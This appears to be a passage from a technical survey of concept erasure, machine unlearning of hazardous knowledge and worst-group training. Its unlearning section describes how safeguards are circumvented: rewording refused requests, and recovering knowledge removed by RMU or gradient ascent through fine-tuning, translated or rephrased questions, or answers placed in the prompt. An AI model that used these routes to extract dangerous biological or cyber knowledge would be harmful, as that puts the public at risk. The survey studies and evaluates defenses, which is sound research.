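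Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, instead look for a projection that makes the whole distribution of representations the same in every group. They measure the remaining difference with a quantity called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

- MMD² = (average similarity within group 1) + (average similarity within group 2) − 2 × (average similarity across groups)

The similarity of two points is exp(−distance² / 2σ²), which is 1 for identical points and falls toward 0 as they move apart. Suppose group 1 has the values −1 and 1 equally often, group 2 always has the value 0, and σ = 1. Both means are 0, so a linear eraser would change nothing, but squaring the values still separates the groups. MMD² is 0 only when the distributions match, and here it is 0.568 + 1 − 1.213 ≈ 0.35. In practice the researchers also run a version of LEACE first, because minimizing MMD on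 a finite sample may leave a difference between the means.

Obliviator, a method by Akbari and colleagues, uses a related measure, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). HSIC sums the squared covariances between smooth functions of the representation and smooth functions of the attribute. With a suitable choice of functions, it is zero only if the representation and attribute are independent. Obliviator trains a series of encoders that lower HSIC for gender while keeping it high for the task and the original representation.

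Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, object that a high HSIC doesn't guarantee that much information has survived. Their alternative trains an encoder e and a decoder d, and gives the decoder the attribute z for free:

- minimize the average of ‖x − d(e(x), z)‖² + λ HSIC(e(x), z)

The decoder already has gender, so the encoder doesn't need to store it, but the encoder must store everything else needed to rebuild x. The researchers prove that if the decoder rebuilds x perfectly and e(x) is independent of z, no classifier can recover z from e(x) and no other encoding independent of z keeps more information.

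They tested the method on the biographies Ravfogel used for INLP. The figures below are approximate and come from newly trained classifiers. The last column shows Obliviator's profession accuracy at a similar gender accuracy.

| Representations from | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy | Profession accuracy, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
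| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

Gender could still be predicted from LLaMA's representations more accurately than by always guessing the more common gender, which is right about 54% of the time. The proof doesn't rule this out because it describes a model that meets both conditions exactly, and training may not produce one. It also assumes that gender is independent of all the other information the representations should keep, which is false when most surgeons in the data are men.

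In the same paper, Simai and colleagues applied the fairness method to a safety task, reducing toxicity in a language model's output. They trained the encoder and decoder on the model's activations, with toxicity as the attribute. As the model wrote, they decoded each activation as both "non-toxic" and "toxic", subtracted the second result from the first, and added the difference to the activation. The average toxicity score fell from 0.163 to 0.074. This was a small gain over simpler steering methods, which reached 0.076–0.095 when the text stayed about equally close to the prompt's topic.

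### Hidden overall, readable within a class

Ravfogel and colleagues trained INLP's classifiers within single professions to prevent what He and colleagues call conditional leakage, where an attribute that is hidden across the whole dataset can still be predicted among people with the same task label. Suppose 100 biographies describe 40 male surgeons, 10 female surgeons, 10 male nurses and 40 female nurses, and a model encodes each biography as two numbers. The first is 10 for a surgeon and 0 for a nurse, and the second is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man.

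The average is (8, 0) for men and (2, 1) for women. A linear eraser has to remove the difference, (−6, 1), and the only combination of the two numbers that does not change along that direction is first + 6 × second. After erasure, that leaves each person with a single score:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeons | 10 | 16 |
| Nurses | 0 | 6 |
| Average | 8 | 8 |

The average scores for men and women now match, so gender is linearly guarded. But anyone who knows that a person is a surgeon can still infer the person's gender from the score. Erasure has also made the professions harder to separate. A male surgeon now scores only 4 points above a female nurse, down from 10.

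Nonlinear erasure can't avoid this problem. He and colleagues prove that if profession and gender are associated, any representation that is independent of gender overall but still carries information about profession must reveal gender within at least one profession. They identify this as the known conflict in fair classification between demographic parity and equal error rates across groups.

Even when gender and profession are not associated, hiding gender overall doesn't guarantee that it is hidden within each profession. Suppose there are 25 female surgeons, 25 male surgeons, 25 female nurses and 25 male nurses, and the representation is 1 for female surgeons and male nurses and 0 for everyone else. Half of the women and half of the men have a 1, so no classifier can predict gender from the representation better than chance. But a classifier that is also given the profession can predict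 gender exactly.

He and colleagues tested this on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute to hide was whether the patient had a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. The two are strongly associated, since 1,253 of the 1,423 images with a tube also show a collapsed lung. The table gives AUROCs, with the last column for TC-LEACE, a variant that equalizes the group means within each diagnosis instead of overall.

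| | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Chest tube, all patients | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Chest tube, within each diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

After LEACE, the representation still predicted a chest tube within each diagnosis. An auditor who checked only the AUROC across all patients might conclude that the representation revealed nothing beyond the diagnosis, because that AUROC was 0.804 and the diagnosis alone reaches 0.886. The overall AUROC also makes TC-LEACE appear to leak more than LEACE, although the two leak about equally within a diagnosis and TC-LEACE preserves much more of the task.

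In the biography example, TC-LEACE would delete the gender number and leave the profession number alone. It protects only against linear classifiers, which is why a neural network can do so well in the last row. The X-ray evidence is limited in places, with only 34 images per test fold showing a tube without a collapsed lung. On the face photographs, the improvement in task performance was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

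A cruder defense, which subtracts each group's average from its members' representations, made matters worse. It raised the neural network's AUROC within diagnoses by 0.066–0.142 over the original representations. The biographies show how this can happen. If the model had stored only the profession number, gender would not have been readable within a profession. Aligning the averages of 8 and 2 would raise every woman's score by 6 relative to the men's, which would reveal gender.

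Linear erasure can also hurt the smallest groups. In *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, erasing the background from Waterbirds images with LEACE lowered worst-group accuracy from 56.5% to 13.7%. Training a transformation to separate bird type from background before applying LEACE raised it to 74.5%. The main comparison measured leakage with a linear probe over all the images, so it doesn't show whether the background was still readable within each type of bird.

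### What perfect erasure costs

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) asks how much information can survive if no classifier at all can recover the attribute. Entropy, H, measures in bits how much one learns on average from being told the value of a variable, so a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. Mutual information, I, measures how many bits one variable reveals about another. If R is the erased version of a representation X, and Z is the attribute, then

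- I(R; X) = I(R; X, Z), because R is computed from X alone
- I(R; X, Z) = I(R; Z) + I(R; X | Z), by the chain rule
- I(R; Z) = 0, because the erasure is perfect
- so I(R; X) = I(R; X | Z) ≤ H(X | Z)

The erased representation can therefore keep at most the information that X carries once the attribute is known. For example, identifying one of eight equally common words, four male and four female, takes 3 bits, and 1 of those bits is gender. Perfect erasure can keep at most the other 2 bits, which it can do by giving paired words like "king" and "queen" the same vector. Any information kept beyond that leaks at least as much information about gender.

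For a two-valued attribute, the loss in this setting never has to exceed one bit. The paper assumes that each representation belongs to only one group and that there are finitely many representations. It also warns that the limit may not be reachable for every dataset.

It matters more whether the task depends on the lost bit. For a task label Y, the same argument gives I(R; Y) ≤ H(Y | Z). Among the 100 surgeons and nurses, profession has 1 bit of entropy, but only 0.72 bits once gender is known, so a perfectly erased representation can carry at most 0.72 bits about profession. In the training set that Marks and colleagues built, every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so the limit is zero.

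*TEMPER* (2026) studies how to remove attributes such as gender from the stored vectors that face recognition systems compare to verify a person's identity. Because each person has a fixed gender label, a vector that identified people perfectly would also reveal their gender. Removing gender therefore makes verification less accurate.

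## Dangerous knowledge that survives unlearning

Language models learn from text that includes explanations of how to modify viruses or break into computers. Developers train chat models to refuse requests for such information, but users often get around refusals by rewording the request. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, argue for training that removes the knowledge itself, because a model can't reveal information it lacks, even when its refusals fail. Researchers call this unlearning.

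To measure dangerous knowledge in models, Li and colleagues commissioned 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, at a cost of over $200,000. Publishing questions about dangerous facts would help attackers, so the benchmark, WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), covers closely related facts instead. A low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge needed for misuse, but a model with a high score may still be unable to help build a weapon, because that also takes reasoning.

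Much of this knowledge has good uses. Security professionals, for example, need to know what attackers know. Li and colleagues therefore suggest serving the unlearned model to the public and the original to approved users.

### Three ways to unlearn

Developers usually give an unlearning method two collections of text, a forget set about the unwanted subject and a retain set about everything else.

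Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training on the forget set, so it raises the loss on predicting the next token instead of lowering it. Since this can damage the whole model, most versions also lower the loss on the retain set:

- minimize −L(forget) + α L(retain)

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, used gradient ascent to make a small model forget Korean but keep English. The loss on Korean rose from 3.5 to 35.1, while the loss on English rose only from 4.94 to 5.08. A model that knew nothing and gave every token the same probability would have a loss of about 12.5. So gradient ascent trained the model to avoid Korean rather than making it ignorant, and a model can avoid Korean while still storing what it learned.

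Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues developed, works on activations. It picks a random vector u and a scale c. Training then moves the activations h(x) at a chosen layer toward c·u when the text is hazardous, and keeps them near the original model's activations h₀(x) when it is not:

- minimize ‖h(x) − c·u‖² on the forget set, plus α ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖² on the retain set

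After RMU, later layers receive nearly the same vector for every hazardous question, which leaves them little information for answering. This is almost the opposite of linear erasure, since pushing hazardous text away from ordinary text should make the two easier for a linear probe to separate.

Developers can also train a model on false facts. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, took multiple-choice questions and wrote a statement for each wrong answer. To remove the fact that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, for example, they would train the model on text giving other years.

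### Recovering facts that the test held out

After unlearning, a low score could mean that the facts have gone from the weights, or that the model still stores them but no longer produces them. Deeb and Roger designed an evaluation to tell the two apart. They start from a strict definition of removal. If Y is the answer to a question, θ the original weights and U(θ) the weights after unlearning, then the method has removed the answer only if

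- I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, as in the limit on perfect erasure. In other words, if the World Health Organization had started in 1949 instead, the unlearned weights would be no different.

Nobody can calculate exactly how much unlearned knowledge remains in a real model's weights, so researchers estimate it using facts that can't be guessed from one another. For example, knowing that Pac-Man came out in 1980 doesn't help with the year Juan Carlos I became king of Spain. They unlearn all the facts, retrain the model on four fifths of them and test it on the rest. If the model then answers correctly on the held-out facts, the retraining can't have taught it those answers, so they must still have been in the weights after unlearning.

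To check this reasoning, they invented names and birth years and gave the same extra training to a model that had never seen them. It got at most 31.2% of the held-out years right, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four choices.

Their main experiments used Llama 3 8B and three sets of facts from its original training: the years of historical events, questions from MMLU, and 785 WMDP questions that remained after they removed overlapping ones. They measured

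- recovery rate = (unlearned model's held-out accuracy after the extra training) ÷ (original model's held-out accuracy after the same training)

The recovery rate was at least 88% for gradient ascent, RMU and false facts on all three sets, counting only versions of the model that lost no more than 5% of their accuracy on retained material. Even when RMU was made strong enough to reduce that accuracy to 25%, the years of historical events could still be recovered.

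Even after complete removal, a model that guesses still gets a quarter of the answers right, so if the original model scored 80%, the recovery rate would be about 31%, not zero. The one exception was the invented birth years, which the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning. On these, gradient ascent and false facts had recovery rates below 35%, close to what guessing would give, but RMU's rate was still high. So a benchmark that first teaches a model some facts and then removes them may make unlearning look more effective than it is on knowledge from pretraining, the main training on a large body of text.

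Failure to recover the facts wouldn't prove that the model had lost them. A method might hide each fact in a different part of the model, so that training on some would not uncover the rest. Deeb and Roger tested a similar case by making a model hide certain people's birth years but not others'. Accuracy on the hidden years fell from 98% to 35%, and the extra training brought it back to 83%. The evaluation also doesn't cover skills such as programming, because it's hard to divide a skill into independent facts.

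Li and colleagues had reported that linear probes couldn't recover what RMU removed, but Deeb and Roger point out that probes detect information in activations and may miss information in the weights. Elazar and Goldberg tested new classifiers on held-out examples, but those classifiers used the output of a frozen encoder, so that kind of test would have missed information left only in the weights.

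### Rephrased questions and unrelated text

Deeb and Roger assumed that an attacker already has some of the removed facts. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, tested attackers who have none. They modified two chat models with RMU and with LLMU, a gradient-ascent method that also keeps the model's output on ordinary text close to the original's. They then reworded the test questions, translated them, or added solved questions on other subjects before them. In a separate test, they trained the unlearned models on general web text. The table gives accuracy on WMDP's biology questions.

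| Model and method | Original | After unlearning | Best result from rewording | After training on web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, LLMU | 66.3% | 18.5% | 25.4% | 66.2% |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 66.3% | 14.6% | 29.3% | 65.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, LLMU | 71.0% | 3.0% | 37.4% | 72.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, RMU | 71.0% | 10.8% | 21.3% | 72.0% |

The scores after unlearning are below 25% because the models often gave no valid answer. When Llama answered after LLMU, it was right 59% of the time, so LLMU had mostly taught it to stop answering. After RMU, it was right only 30% of the time when it answered, which suggests RMU also disrupted the answers themselves.

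Doshi and Stickland report that rewording raised accuracy by up to 1,750%, but that was a rise from 1.0% to 17.8% on the cybersecurity questions, which is still worse than guessing. The last column is much stronger evidence. After training on general web text, every score returned to within a point of the original or above it, even though such text contains little of what the biology questions ask and so can hardly have taught the models the answers. Doshi and Stickland conclude that unlearning trained a filter that stops the model from answering.

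When the researchers used LLMU against the biology questions, it also lowered Llama's MMLU score from 65.1% to 51.2%.

*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) uses null-space projection, the operation in INLP, and reports lower WMDP scores than RMU with slightly higher MMLU scores. But RMU also achieved low WMDP scores before the extra training reversed them. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) still lists recovery by further training as a known weakness of unlearning.

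### Leaving the text out

A developer could instead keep the facts out of the training data. Deeb and Roger considered this impractical because training sets are so large. But O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training and didn't lower general test scores. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. A keyword search flagged the 8.42% of documents in the main training set that contained at least two terms from a list about biological threats. One version of the filter dropped all flagged documents. Another used a classifier to review the flagged documents in the final phase of training, and dropped 4.96% of that phase's documents, where the keyword search alone would have dropped 9.36%.

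The filtered models substantially resisted 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens of related scientific text, more than ten times as much training as the best methods applied after pretraining could withstand. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not a lot for a determined attacker, and suggest that collecting good training text may be harder than running the training.

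Thinking of a filtered model as ignorant helps explain the limits of filtering. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking, a method that scrambles activations on harmful text, prevented this, but no defense withstood further training combined with such a passage. Filtering also seems to work less well against tendencies such as toxicity. The researchers suspect this is because a model needs precise information to answer a technical question but not to be rude.

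They also tried training on false facts. They had another model rewrite the biothreat papers with errors and added the results to the filtered training data, but this often raised the test scores. They suspect that the text made the model more familiar with biology vocabulary, which helped it exploit patterns in the questions. For example, choosing the longest answer gets 46% of WMDP's biology questions right.

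*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that most leading AI companies already do some basic data filtering. Its method filters individual tokens because harmless documents often contain unwanted passages, and dropping whole documents loses good text.

### Copying the model into a fresh network

Filtering requires sorting all the training data and training a new model, so Lee and colleagues looked for a way to use an existing one. They trained one small model on English and Korean, and another, the oracle, on English alone. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model until its outputs matched the oracle's almost exactly. When they trained both models on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster than the oracle did. Two models can therefore behave almost identically while one still has knowledge that further training can bring out.

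By contrast, a new network that started from random weights and was trained to copy the oracle's outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle. Lee and colleagues used this kind of training, called distillation, on models that had gone through ordinary unlearning. The new networks learned the models' behavior without inheriting their weights, and in some cases they were almost as slow to relearn the subject as a model trained on filtered data.

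Distilling into a new network is expensive, so they also tried damaging the old one partway:

- θ′ = (1 − α) θ + α β N

The method damages the unlearned model by replacing each weight θ with (1 − α)θ + αβN, where N is random noise and α and β are chosen between 0 and 1. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.5 and noise of 0.2 give 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.212. The damaged model then learns to copy the undamaged one. Higher α gave more resistance but needed more training. At its strongest, the method matched the results of filtering with 60–80% of the computation, and needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

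Those results come from small models and artificial subjects such as Korean or multiplication. On WMDP, with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2, the method slowed relearning but lowered MMLU by 4.88 points on average, and other methods achieved a similar balance between the two. Lee and colleagues attribute this to too little distillation, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the original training data.

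### Suppression during pretraining

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combine filtering with gradient ascent, applying both before training ends. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed the most medical 20% of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one gradient-ascent step on some of the removed documents. The table shows how many million tokens of medical papers each model then had to train on to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model.

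| Method | 113 million parameters | 1.03 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Token filtering | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Document filtering with suppression | 0.39 | 2.09 |

Suppression made relearning about 20 times as hard in the largest model, while RMU made little difference at either size. Nadaf also found that projecting out persona directions during training prevented misalignment, but doing so after training was much less effective.

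Filtering alone looks much weaker here than in O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, but the two studies measured different things. A model can probably get better at predicting medical papers just by learning their writing style, whereas WMDP tests knowledge of particular facts. The models were also much smaller, so the factor of 20 may not hold for the models companies release.

### Demographic attributes and dangerous facts

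| | Demographic attributes | Dangerous knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| What researchers remove | The author's race, gender or age, which the model infers from each text | Facts the model stores in its weights |
| Who might recover it | Anyone who uses the vectors, even someone who means no harm | Someone who wants to cause harm |
| Can that person change the model? | No, they train a new classifier on its output | Yes, if the weights are public or the developer offers fine-tuning |
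| What counts as success | A new classifier does no better than chance | Relearning takes as much work as it would for a model that never saw the text |

The first row shows why filtering training data helps only with facts. A model trained on no text about a virus can't answer questions about it, but a tweet contains clues to its author's dialect however the model was trained. Filtering stops working once a passage in the prompt supplies the dangerous fact, because the model can then get it from the input, as it can with dialect.

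The third row depends on how the developer releases the model. Li and colleagues proposed unlearning mainly for models that companies keep on their own servers, where the company can unlearn again after a customer fine-tunes the model and before serving it. Once the weights are public, an attacker can fine-tune a copy and the developer cannot repeat the unlearning on it. Deeb and Roger accept that safety does not require removing the information if it is hard enough to extract, but they say it is difficult to verify that extraction is hard enough.

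An attacker who can train the model can always teach it the facts again, given enough text. Researchers can therefore only compare how much training this takes with how much a model trained on filtered data would need. Elazar and Goldberg could use a different standard and compare their results with chance.

The safety researchers seem to have reached this problem without using the fairness results. Deeb and Roger, Doshi and Stickland, O'Brien and colleagues, and Lee and colleagues cite neither Elazar and Goldberg nor LEACE. Lee and colleagues mention unlearning for fairness, but only to distinguish its goal from theirs. Li and colleagues cite LEACE in one sentence, as a method for erasing gender that nobody had shown to work on scientific knowledge. They credit RMU to representation engineering, a line of work on reading and controlling activations. Unlearning began as a way to delete people's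 data for privacy. Deeb and Roger modeled their testing advice on a 2019 guide to evaluating defenses against adversarial attacks.

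## Training for the worst-served group

Worst-group training changes the objective so that a model can't score well by relying on a variable that works for most examples but fails for a few. Erasure, adversarial training and unlearning are instead meant to remove something from the model.

Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over all training images. In Waterbirds, only 56 of the 4,795 training images (1.2%) show a water bird on land. Suppose a model has a loss of 1.0 on those 56 images and 0.1 on all the others, for an average of about 0.11. Halving the loss on the 56 images would lower the average by 0.006, while reducing the loss on the others from 0.1 to 0.09 would lower it by 0.010. In this example, slightly improving predictions that are already good lowers the average more than greatly improving the worst ones.

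### Raising the weight of the failing group

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) trains a model to minimize its loss under the worst distribution in a chosen set. If the set is very broad, the worst distribution may be one that would never occur, and the model's predictions become needlessly cautious. Group DRO narrows the set to mixtures of a few groups that the researcher defines in advance. In the Waterbirds image dataset, one such mixture consists entirely of water birds on land backgrounds.

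Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, worked out how to apply group DRO to large neural networks. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the groups' losses, so it can't exceed the highest of them. The worst mixture is therefore just the worst group, and the objective is

- minimize over θ: the maximum over groups g of L_g(θ)

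where θ stands for the model's parameters and L_g for its average training loss on group g. Training requires a group label for every example, but the finished model doesn't need one.

An earlier algorithm picked the group with the highest loss at each step, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable in some settings. Theirs gives every group a weight q_g, with the weights adding up to 1, and alternates two updates:

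1. Multiply each group's weight by exp(η L_g), where η is a step size, then divide all the weights by their sum.
2. Adjust the model's parameters to lower the weighted loss, Σ q_g L_g.

Take two groups with losses of 0.1 and 1.0, starting weights of one half each, and a step size of 1. The first update gives

- group 1: 0.5 × e^0.1 = 0.553
- group 2: 0.5 × e^1.0 = 1.359

Dividing each by their sum, 1.912, gives new weights of 0.29 and 0.71. The model's next update then counts group 2's loss about two and a half times as heavily as group 1's. If the losses stayed the same, another round would give 0.14 and 0.86. Once the model improves enough on group 2 to make the losses equal, the weights stop changing. A step size of 1 is large. With a step size of 0.01, the first round would move the weights only to 0.498 and 0.502, so the training would shift gradually between groups.

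The algorithm takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training. For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues prove that it approaches the best possible worst-group loss, with an error that shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T over T steps. Neural network losses are not convex, so the evidence that the algorithm works for them is experimental.

### Why group DRO needed strong regularization

Sagawa and colleagues tested the method on Waterbirds and two other datasets, with one group for each combination of a label and a spurious feature.

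- CelebA contains photographs of celebrities. The task is to tell blond hair from dark hair, and the spurious feature is gender. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men.
- MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Contradictions in this dataset often contain words such as "never" and "nobody", so negation is the spurious feature. The smallest of the six groups has 1,521 of the 206,175 pairs, in which the second sentence contains a negation but follows from the first.

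The table gives accuracy on new examples. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever group the model does worst.

| Dataset and training | Average, ordinary | Average, group DRO | Worst group, ordinary | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, trained to convergence | 97.3% | 97.4% | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| CelebA, trained to convergence | 94.8% | 94.7% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI, trained to convergence | 82.5% | 82.0% | 65.7% | 66.4% |
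| Waterbirds, stopped early | 93.8% | 93.2% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA, stopped early | 94.6% | 91.8% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI, stopped early | 82.8% | 81.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

The models in the first three rows trained until they fitted nearly every training example, including at least 99% of the worst group. When every group's loss is close to zero, group DRO has almost nothing left to correct. The failures appeared only on new examples. Group DRO helped somewhat on Waterbirds but did little or nothing on the other two datasets.

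Regularization restricts a model so that it can't fit its training data perfectly. Sagawa and colleagues tried stopping the training early, as in the last three rows, and penalizing large parameters up to 10,000 times as heavily as usual. A restricted model has to make some errors, and the training objective determines which groups they affect. Under ordinary training, they affected the small groups, and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds dropped from 60.0% to 6.7%. Under group DRO, worst-group accuracy rose from 76.9% to 86.0%, although average accuracy fell from 97.4% to 93.2%.

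The model still generalized less well on small groups. On Waterbirds with the heavy penalty, accuracy on the smallest group was 15.4 points lower on new images than on training images, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. The researchers therefore added C/√n to each group's loss before taking the maximum, where n is the group's size and C is a constant. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for a group of 56 images and 0.03 for a group of 3,600. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

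Group DRO draws on both fairness research and robust optimization, which has roots in operations research. Sagawa and colleagues credit the group version to studies of shifts in labels and data sources, but their paper opens by citing work on models that fail particular demographic groups. Hashimoto, a coauthor, had already used DRO for fairness in 2018, in a method that needs no group labels.

### Balancing the data or retraining the last layer

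The simplest alternative to group DRO is to sample every group equally often, so that the 56 rare images count as much as the thousands of common ones. Sagawa and colleagues tuned both methods and compared them. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Balanced sampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
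| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

On the two image datasets, balancing achieved most of the improvement, and on Waterbirds it also reduced average accuracy less. On MultiNLI it did worse than ordinary training. Sagawa and colleagues suspect that the fixed weights overemphasized the rare group. Group DRO's weights change with the losses, so a group's weight falls again once the model does well on it.

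Fixed weights can also fail for a mathematical reason. Suppose training can end in one of three states. In state A, the model has a loss of 0 on group 1 and 1 on group 2. State B is the reverse, and in state C both losses are 0.6. If group 1 has weight w and group 2 has weight 1 − w, the weighted loss is 1 − w in A, w in B and 0.6 in C. Either w or 1 − w is always 0.5 or less, so no choice of weights makes C the best state, even though its worst-group loss is the lowest. This couldn't happen with a convex loss, because the parameters halfway between A and B would have a loss of at most 0.5 on both groups. Sagawa and colleagues prove that in the convex case some set of weights always gives the same answer as DRO, but finding those weights is as hard as solving the DRO problem.

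Another alternative keeps the biased model and retrains only its last layer. Deep feature reweighting, which Kirichenko and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses group labels to build a small dataset with groups of equal size and fits a new final layer to it. This can only work if the representation below that layer already contains the right feature. The same was true of SHIFT on the Gemma models, where refitting the final classifier restored most of its accuracy.

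*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compares group DRO and last-layer retraining with three newer methods for image classifiers. The newer methods use tools that explain which features a model relies on. The tests were deliberately harsh, with little training data, a very strong spurious correlation, and the same correlation in the validation data used to tune each method. The explanation-based methods generally did better. The most consistent was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which adds altered versions of the training images to the data.

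The comparison is somewhat unfair to group DRO, because Delzer and Bender applied it to an already biased model, whereas developers normally use it from the start of training. Their practical objections apply either way. Researchers often can't label groups by hand, and the study's automatic labeling tool worked poorly when the rare groups were very small. Tuning was also unreliable. If a validation set contains only ten images from the rare group, each image changes that group's accuracy by ten points, so choosing the best settings is partly luck. Delzer and Bender add that independent benchmarks of such methods have reported mixed results, and that ordinary training sometimes matched or outperformed them.

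### When the groups are people

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a chat assistant learns to produce answers that score well with a reward model, which has learned its scores from people's comparisons of pairs of answers. The usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that a person prefers answer a to answer b with probability

- σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

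Here r is the score, so an answer that scores one point higher wins 73% of the time.

Pooling everyone's comparisons can hide a minority's preferences, just as averaging over images can hide errors on a small group. If 90% of annotators like short answers and 10% need detailed ones, a single reward model will favor short answers, and the assistant will give them to everyone.

Two methods from 2024 applied the worst-group objective to this problem. The first, MaxMin-RLHF by Chakraborty and colleagues, learns several reward models instead of one. According to *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (Sahu and Wells, 2026), it fits them by expectation–maximization, which alternates between estimating which reward model explains each person's choices and refitting the models. The assistant is then trained to maximize its score under whichever reward model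 rates it lowest.

Group robust preference optimization, by Ramesh and colleagues, assumes that the groups are known. It builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the assistant on the comparisons without a reward model. For one comparison, the DPO loss is

- −log σ(m), where m = β × (change in the log-probability of the preferred answer − change in the log-probability of the rejected answer)

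Both changes are relative to a reference model, and β is a constant. The loss falls as training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Ramesh and colleagues minimize the average DPO loss of the group where it is highest. They give more weight to groups with larger losses, much as Sagawa and colleagues do.

A group can be a kind of prompt instead of a set of people. Sahu and Wells describe a 2022 method that comes close to this by adjusting the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons.

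### More kinds of worst case

Even if developers protect every group, the prompts and preferences within a group can change after training. *TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) extends DPO to guard against changes at three levels, with a separate limit on the size of the change at each level.

At the group level, their method limits how much weight the worst group can get. If two groups make up 90% and 10% of the training data and the limit is 0.2, the smaller group's weight can rise to 30% but no further. At the prompt level, the method trains on slightly altered versions of the vectors that represent the prompts, choosing the alterations that raise the loss most. At the preference level, it assumes that up to a fraction ρ of the labels may be wrong. In the worst case, this makes the loss for one comparison

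- −log σ(m) + ρ × max(m, 0)

The added penalty grows with m, which keeps training from making the model ever more confident. The loss is lowest when σ(m) = 1 − ρ, so with ρ = 0.1, training stops raising the probability the model gives the recorded preference once it reaches 90%.

If the limits on prompts and preferences are both zero, the method reduces to group DRO with limited weights. Jian and Yang report that the method matches or beats standard DPO and earlier robust versions when the test data differ from the training data. Their theoretical bound on the error shrinks with the fourth root of the smallest group's size, so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data from that group.

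### The objection that the worst case is too cautious

Protecting against more kinds of change can make training too cautious. Even plain group DRO has a problem when a group's loss is high because no model could lower it. Suppose the people in group A disagree so much that their comparisons are like coin flips. Their average DPO loss can't fall below log 2, about 0.69. Group B has a loss of 0.5 that better training could reduce to 0.2. Because A's loss is higher, the worst-group objective doesn't reward improving on B.

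One way around this is to use regret, which measures how much worse a choice does than the best choice available in the same situation. In this example, group A's regret is zero and group B's is 0.3, so a regret-based objective would focus training on group B.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) applies the idea to errors in the reward model. Long training against a reward model can keep raising an assistant's score while its answers get worse, because the reward model only approximates what people want. The standard robust remedy maximizes the worst plausible score, whereas this paper's method minimizes the worst plausible regret.

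Suppose the reward model scores answer A at 1 and answer B at 0, and the true scores may differ from these by a total of 2 points. The assistant gives answer A with probability p, where p is at least one half.

- In the worst case for the expected score, the whole error falls on the likelier answer, A. The expected score is p − 2p = −p, which is highest at p = 0.5.
- In the worst case for regret, A may really be 3 points better than B, which costs the assistant 3(1 − p) compared with always giving A. Or B may be 1 point better than A, which costs p compared with always giving B. The larger of the two is smallest when 3(1 − p) = p, so p = 0.75.

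Under the standard remedy, the assistant chooses A or B with equal probability, ignoring the evidence that A is better. Under the regret-based remedy, it sometimes chooses B but favors A. Wang and colleagues prove that if the reward model ranks the answers correctly, even if its scores are wrong, the regret-based choice is at least as good as the standard robust one.

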